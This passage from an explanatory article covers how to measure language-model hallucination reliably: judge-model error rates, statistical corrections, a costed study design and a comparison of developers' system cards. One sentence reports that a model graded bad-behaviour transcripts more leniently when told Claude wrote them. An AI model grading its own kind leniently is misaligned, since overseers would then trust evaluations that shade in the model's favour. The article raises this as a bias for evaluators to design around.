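The judge wrongly flagged 27% of Mistral's sound answers, compared with 12% of Llama's. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The correction removed too few false alarms and then added hallucinations to the count to make up for misses, so the estimate rose. Mistral's long answers are a likely cause, since the judges in this study made more errors on long answers.

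Gemma's result is less conclusive. The differences from Llama in recall and true-negative rate are small enough to be chance, and the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points either way. The uncorrected figure was closer than the corrected one, but the correction could have failed because 300 labelled answers don't measure the judge's error rates precisely enough.

### Comparing two generators

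Borrowed error rates are most dangerous when an evaluator wants to know which of two generators is better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-subject exam for language models. The exam has known answers, so the judge's results could be compared with the true difference between the models.

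In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but uncorrected labels from Mistral Large, the judge, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the labels with the Rogan–Gladen formula and shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma and did better for Qwen. Its recall plus its true-negative rate, minus 1, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

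Fiedler recommends reporting that sum minus 1, known as Youden's J, for each generator, along with the difference between generators. In the earlier example, an evaluator could have used the difference to spot the problem with Mistral-7B, whose J is 0.17 lower than Llama's (95% interval roughly 0.05 to 0.28), but not the one with Gemma-2-9B, whose J is almost the same as Llama's. The judge had lower recall and a higher true-negative rate for Gemma than for Llama. These differences nearly cancel in J, but both lower the observed hallucination rate. Evaluators should therefore compare recall and true-negative rate separately.

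In mathematics, Fiedler's intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a clear gap between two generators that were practically equal. Passing this check is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a shared correction.

### Prediction-powered inference

An evaluator who has human labels for the generator under study can use them more directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a small labelled sample with a model's predictions for a much larger one. For a hallucination rate, the basic version is

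estimate = judge's rate on the large set + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample.

Suppose GPT-5.4 labels another 10,000 of Mistral's answers and flags 57.0%. On the 300 answers with human labels, it flagged 58.7% and the annotator flagged 51.0%, so it overestimated by 7.7 points. The corrected estimate for the large set is 57.0 − 7.7, or 49.3%. This method is valid however bad the judge is, because the human labels are used to measure its bias on the same kind of answer, but a better judge gives a narrower confidence interval.

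With a poor judge, the basic version can be less precise than the human labels alone, a weakness that *PPI++* (2023) corrects by adding a factor λ. As written out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate becomes

λ × (judge's rate on the large set) + average of (human label − λ × judge's label) on the labelled sample.

With λ = 0 the evaluator ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 this is the basic version. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. The table shows 95% margins for Mistral's hallucination rate, calculated from Valjakka and colleagues' counts for two judges and assuming 10,000 further answers:

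| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 human labels alone | ±5.7 points | ±5.7 points |
| Basic version (λ = 1) | ±5.0 | ±6.1 |
| Best λ (0.64 and 0.43) | ±4.5 | ±5.1 |

Qwen's labels make the estimate worse in the basic version and slightly better with the best λ. With GPT-5.4 and the best λ, 300 human labels give about as good an estimate as 480 would alone. The saving is useful, but 10,000 free labels from a good judge can't replace a few hundred more human labels.

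The Rogan–Gladen correction saves less human labelling when people have to label each generator's answers anyway. Lee and colleagues worked out when it gives a better estimate than counting hallucinations in the same number of human-labelled answers. If the judge's recall and true-negative rate are equal, both must be at least 0.854 for the correction to do better, even with unlimited judge labels. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on human preferences between chatbot answers, though one was good enough on an easier benchmark.

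Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of those under study, or to have weights that make them equivalent to one. If people label only this year's answers and the hallucination rate changes next year, the old correction can be wrong even if the judge's recall and true-negative rate stay the same. In Fiedler's biology test, the method with separate labels for each generator did correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

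Both methods correct a rate but not the individual labels, so they don't make the judge's labels safe for testing detectors. To check whether the labels are safe for that use, the evaluator should compute each detector's AUROC on the human-labelled answers twice, once with the human labels and once with the judge's, and see whether the detectors rank in the same order.

### When to validate again

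The human labels remain useful after the first check, but what an evaluator can reuse depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the evaluator should do |
|---|---|
| New judge, judge version or prompt | Run the judge again on the stored answers and compare it with the existing human labels |
| New generator | Have people label a random sample of its answers |
| New questions, or instructions that change answer length | Have people label a random sample of the new answers |
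| New detector | Score the stored answers and compare its AUROC under human and judge labels |
| New criterion | Have people relabel the stored answers, starting from the saved evidence |
| Facts may have changed | Have people recheck the labels that depend on them |

A new generator is the most expensive case, and the one where evaluators are most tempted to reuse old error rates. A random sample of about 200 Mistral answers would have included roughly 100 sound ones, usually enough to detect the drop in the judge's true-negative rate from 0.88 to 0.73. The evaluator could then have used the same 200 labels to estimate Mistral's hallucination rate by prediction-powered inference, without using anything measured on Llama.

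## The tradeoffs, shown in a worked design

Labels can't be tolerant of differences in wording, sensitive to small errors, stable for years and cheap all at once. Which of these to give up depends on the study's purpose, so this section describes the conflicts and then resolves them for one case.

### Where the requirements conflict

A matching rule allows for paraphrase by ignoring some differences between two texts, and a false detail can be one of those differences. For example, a tolerance of 1% is reasonable for the number of visitors to a castle, but for the year the *Titanic* sank it would accept anything from 1893 to 1931. An evaluator can set separate tolerances for counts and dates. Wording has no equivalent setting, so a judge told to ignore superfluous detail may also ignore a false detail such as "founded in 1813".

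A formula such as ROUGE-L will give the same label in ten years as it does today, so two scores can differ only because the answers differ. A judge model labels more accurately, but its provider can update or withdraw it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that graders, datasets and policies change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare its safety scores with those in earlier cards. An evaluator can keep the judge fixed by using an open model and storing its weights. But that judge's knowledge stops at its training date, while newer generators answer questions about later events.

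Splitting an answer into claims shows where an error is, but it also gives the checker more chances to make a mistake. According to Aigazine, OpenAI found that 0.8% of the claims by an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, were incorrect. A checker that wrongly rejected 1% of true claims would raise more false alarms than there were errors to find. Marking spans also requires choosing a unit. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the annotations and the metric use characters, words, entities or sentences.

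Human labels come closest to the target, but they don't cover a new model's answers. At 200 labels per model, a leaderboard of 20 models needs 4,000 labels, plus 200 for each new release. This is why researchers still test detectors on old answers, such as those in RAGTruth.

Publishing a test set lets other people find its mistakes, as Haas and colleagues did with SimpleQA. It also lets developers train on the questions, either deliberately or because copies turn up in scraped web pages. As a compromise, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks models, released 600 questions from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, and kept the other 90% or so private. Outsiders can see what the questions are like, but they can't check the reference answers behind most of the score.

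### The task, the criterion and refusals

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare three detectors: semantic entropy, a probe of hidden states, and self-evaluation. Two open-weight generators each answer the same 2,500 trivia questions, giving 5,000 answers, and the evaluator can afford 600 human labels. The questions ask about facts that don't change. They all come from one set because hallucination rates in *HalluScan* varied 37-fold between subject areas, so a detector could score well on a mixed set just by recognising the subject.

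The generators have no source document, so annotators judge answers by factual correctness, using sources available on the day of labelling. If a search neither confirms nor refutes a specific claim, they label the answer "undetermined". The evaluator computes AUROC first without these answers and then with them counted as hallucinated. Annotators label hedged errors as hallucinated but mark them so that readers can separate them.

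The design counts refusals as a separate category and excludes them from the AUROC, because including them can reverse a comparison between generators. Kulkarni and colleagues found that Gemma models often declined to answer, which gave them low scores on a version of BERTScore but better scores from Critic and the judge.

The study also needs a clear denominator for its error rate. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers and abstentions. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports that GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and an accuracy of 57% on AA-Omniscience, so it was wrong on 0.86 × 43%, or 37%, of all questions. By this definition, a model that gets 99 questions right and guesses wrong on the hundredth has a hallucination rate of 100%. The worked study instead reports wrong answers as a share of all questions and as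 a share of attempted questions, along with the number of refusals.

### The judge and what it costs

The judge sees the question, the reference and the answer, with these instructions:

> List every specific claim in the answer. A claim is not false merely because the reference omits it. Reply "hallucinated" if any claim contradicts the reference or is false. Otherwise, reply "undetermined" if you cannot tell whether a specific claim is true, "refusal" if the answer does not attempt the question, and "sound" in all other cases. Ignore length and style.

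Two judges label everything. Each is a fixed, dated version of a model from a company that trained neither generator. The prompt doesn't name the generator, because the name can affect the grade. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but removing the name has no drawback.

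The probe needs training labels, so the second judge also labels 1,000 answers to other questions. This keeps the probe from learning the first judge's peculiarities, though not the mistakes both judges share. The number of judge calls is then:

- 10,000 for the 5,000 answers, with two judges;
- 1,000 for the probe's training answers;
- 800 for relabelling 400 answers, to measure how much each judge varies between runs;
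- 800 for 400 altered answers in the wording tests.

That makes 12,600 calls. If a call uses 750 input tokens and 250 output tokens, the total is 9.45 million input tokens and 3.15 million output tokens. Prices change often, so take $5 and $25 per million as round assumptions, to be replaced with the providers' list prices on the day:

cost = 9.45 × $5 + 3.15 × $25 = $47.25 + $78.75 = $126.

The cost of judging depends most on the estimate of output tokens. If the judges reason at length, using 1,500 output tokens per call, the cost rises to about $520. Even then, it is unlikely to limit the study. Human labeling is more likely to do so, because 600 labels at five minutes each take 50 hours.

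### Dividing up the human labels

| Use | Labels |
|---|---|
| First label for 200 attempted answers from each generator | 400 |
| Second label for 40 of those answers from each generator | 80 |
| Third label where the first two disagree | 20 |
| Checking 400 altered answers | 100 |

The last row assumes that four paraphrase checks take as long as one label, because confirming that a paraphrase kept its meaning rarely requires a search.

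The 400 answers are sampled at random, with the same number from each generator because a judge can make different errors on each. Splitting the labels further, such as by topic, would leave too few in each group for a precise estimate. *HalluScan*, for example, has 50 answers for each combination of generator and subject area. At that size, with half the answers hallucinated, an AUROC of 0.69 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.15.

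Suppose 45% of the answers are hallucinated and a detector's true AUROC is 0.72. If the evaluator computes AUROC separately for each of the two generators and averages the results, the margin of error is about ±0.05 with 400 human labels and ±0.014 with 5,000 judge labels. The human labels are too few to establish a lead of 0.03 between detectors, unless the detectors score the answers very similarly. There are enough judge labels, but errors in them may favour one detector.

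The evaluator can combine both sets in the same way as prediction-powered inference does for a hallucination rate:

corrected lead = judge's lead on all answers + (human lead − judge's lead) on the 400.

For example, semantic entropy might lead the probe by 0.040 under the judge's labels on all 5,000 answers. On the 400 answers that people labelled, it might lead by 0.045 under the judge's labels but only 0.010 under the human labels. The corrected lead is 0.040 + 0.010 − 0.045 = 0.005, so nearly all of the apparent advantage came from the judge's errors. The evaluator resamples whole questions and repeats the calculation to get a confidence interval.

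The evaluator corrects each generator's hallucination rate in a similar way, using that generator's own 200 labels. The Rogan–Gladen formula would allow the evaluator to use error rates from the other generator, but the equal split makes this unnecessary.

### Wording tests and baselines

The 400 altered answers are for the flip-rate test. Half are paraphrases, made from equal numbers of sound and hallucinated answers. The other half are sound answers with one false detail inserted, usually in the middle of a sentence. The evaluator also gives both judges some answers with every sentence repeated. These need no human check.

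The evaluator runs three simple baselines alongside the detectors: answer length, perplexity, and a classifier given only the answer's words. For each detector, the evaluator also fits a model that combines the detector's score with answer length, and reports how much this improves on length alone.

Evaluators have to fix the direction of every score before they see the labels, and should report an AUROC of 0.4 as 0.4 rather than reverse the score to get 0.6. Three of the six detectors in *HalluScan* gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones when tested on generators of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. An evaluator who reversed such a detector after seeing the labels would report a success that users, who don't have the labels, could not have had.

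After the study, the evaluator publishes the answers and labels for half of the questions and keeps the other half to test later detectors.

### Results that would stop the study

The evaluator writes these rules down before collecting any labels:

- **More than 20 of the first 80 double-labelled answers are in dispute.** The study stops and the evaluator rewrites the instructions. The money for third labels would have run out anyway, and people who disagree on a quarter of the answers don't share a criterion.
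- **A judge's recall or true-negative rate is below 0.75 for either generator.** The evaluator drops that judge. If both were 0.75, its labels would shrink real differences between detectors by about half. GPT-5.4 would have failed this rule on Mistral-7B's answers.
- **A judge's flip rate for false edits exceeds its flip rate for paraphrases by less than 0.5.** The evaluator drops that judge too, because its labels depend too much on phrasing.
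- **No detector clearly beats answer length on the human labels.** The study names no winner.

If both judges fail, the comparison relies on the 400 human labels alone and can detect only large differences. The thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a stricter evaluator could defend higher ones. Setting them early matters more than their exact values, because evaluators are inclined to accept almost any result they have already paid for.

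The double-labelled answers come first in the schedule. If the instructions are bad, the evaluator then finds out after 160 labels instead of 600.

### If the answers come from medical documents

Now suppose that the generators answer clinicians' questions from retrieved treatment guidelines. Several choices change:

| Choice | Open questions | Retrieved medical documents |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Factual correctness | Faithfulness to the retrieved passages |
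| Unit | Whole answer | Claim |
| Judge's outside knowledge | Allowed | Forbidden |
| "I can't answer that" | Refusal | Correct if the passages lack the answer |
| Human sample | Random answers | Claims, with more of those the judge rejected |
| Extra wording tests | Repeated sentences | Changed doses, units, negations and patient groups |
| Extra baseline | Words of the answer | Word overlap with the passages |

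A faithfulness check alone would pass an answer that repeats an outdated guideline, so annotators should record each document's edition and mark superseded advice separately.

Evaluators need to check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark that makes both checks and includes medical guidelines among its subjects. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of content that the source didn't support from 83.9% to 29.5%. An evaluator who confirmed only that the cited sources existed would have missed most of the remaining errors.

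Judging also becomes more expensive. If the passages average 2,300 tokens, each call has about 3,050 input tokens. With eight claims per answer, one judge needs 40,000 calls, or 122 million input tokens. At 100 output tokens per call and the same assumed prices, that costs $710 ($610 for input and $100 for output), compared with $50 for one judge in the original study. The evaluator could put all eight claims in one call to save money, but the verdict on one claim might then influence the next.

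Clinicians have to supply the human labels, and a random sample would waste their time. If 2% of claims are unfaithful, 600 randomly chosen claims would include only about 12 errors, so the evaluator samples rejected claims at a higher rate and weights the results to correct for the oversampling.

The largest change is that a detector can have access to the same passages as the judge, whereas in the original study only the judge has access to the reference answer. A detector that prompts a language model to check whether the passages support a claim is doing the same task as the judge, so a high score may only mean that the two models make the same mistakes. The human labels therefore have to determine which detector is better, with the judge's labels as supporting evidence. Semantic entropy also fits this task poorly, because it is 0 when a generator adds the same memorized fact to every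 sampled answer, even if the fact appears in none of the documents.

### How two developers measure hallucination

Developers publish reports called system cards with new models. In these reports, they measure generators instead of comparing detectors, but they have to make the same choices about criteria, questions and graders.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on anonymised ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors. It measured how often Astra's new responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the absolute error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because these conversations are unusually likely to cause hallucinations.

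The choice of conversations may also affect the comparison between models. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of questions, but on different ones. On a test made of the older model's failures, the newer model would look far better even though the two are equally accurate. OpenAI acknowledges this effect in its jailbreak section, saying that earlier models' low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. In its hallucination section, OpenAI doesn't report how many of the flagged errors were Sol's own, so readers can't tell how large the effect is there.

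OpenAI corrects for length in another part of the card. On HealthBench Professional, a test of answers for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. OpenAI mentions no such correction in the hallucination section, although length matters there too.

Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on the public questions of AA-Omniscience, without web search. The score was the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the error bars. It abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic reports this breakdown, so readers can apply a different penalty for errors.

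The public questions may have become easier than the private ones. Artificial Analysis said at the release that models performed similarly on the public part and the full set. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, while Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 57 on the same scale in Anthropic's test. Training on the public questions could explain the gap, but so could Fable's safeguards, which pass some questions to other models, or differences in grading and settings.

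In its section on factual hallucinations, neither developer names the grader or reports how often it agrees with people, which is the main difference from the worked design. A biased grader can still rank two models correctly if it makes the same errors on both, but new models often write longer or shorter answers than old ones, and graders' errors depend on length. Human labels for 200 responses from each model would show whether the grader makes the same errors on both, and would cost little compared with developing the models.

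### One framework or several

A reader can't tell from these two cards whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 hallucinates less, because one developer measured errors in difficult conversations, the other measured short factual answers, and neither result can be converted into the other. Comparing a developer's own cards over time is also hard. In an October 2025 addendum to its GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA. According to hugobowne in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic used a harder version of its false-premise test in the Claude Mythos Preview card, so the results weren't comparable with those in earlier cards.

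A standard framework would solve much of this. Every developer would test its models on the same questions under the same refusal rule, and researchers would find it harder to pick the label source that favours their own detector. Many groups could also share the cost of human labels.

People will rank models anyway, using whatever test is available. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon "the least likely to hallucinate" in its headline, citing benchmarks. Carbon does lead AA-Omniscience v1.1, with a score of 54. But that score rewards correct answers as well as penalising wrong ones, so a model can lead by answering more questions correctly, even if it guesses as often as other models.

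The objection to a single framework is that hallucination covers several different quantities. Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. They define a benchmark by its examples, how the answers were produced, the unit, the possible labels, the annotation rule and the metric, and consider scores directly comparable only if these six elements are sufficiently compatible. A standard that fixed all six for trivia would be wrong for medical documents, as the changes to the worked design show. Kulkarni and colleagues compared metrics and also concluded that no universal approach exists.

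A single test would also become a target for training, and any bias in its judge would affect every published result in the same direction. Its scores might not be comparable over time either, because the test can change. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* before version 1.1, GPT-6 Astra led with 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 had 43. Fable scores three points higher on the new version, so comparing Carbon's 54 on that version with Astra's 44 on the old one would confuse changes in the test with differences between the models.

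Standardising the reporting makes more sense than standardising the criterion. Every evaluation could state its definition of hallucination, its refusal rule, the judge's version and prompt, and the judge's recall and true-negative rate against human labels for each generator. Researchers who use the same criterion could also run their judges and detectors on one shared set of a few hundred human-labelled answers. Someone would have to replace that set regularly as generators changed, and pay for the new labels.
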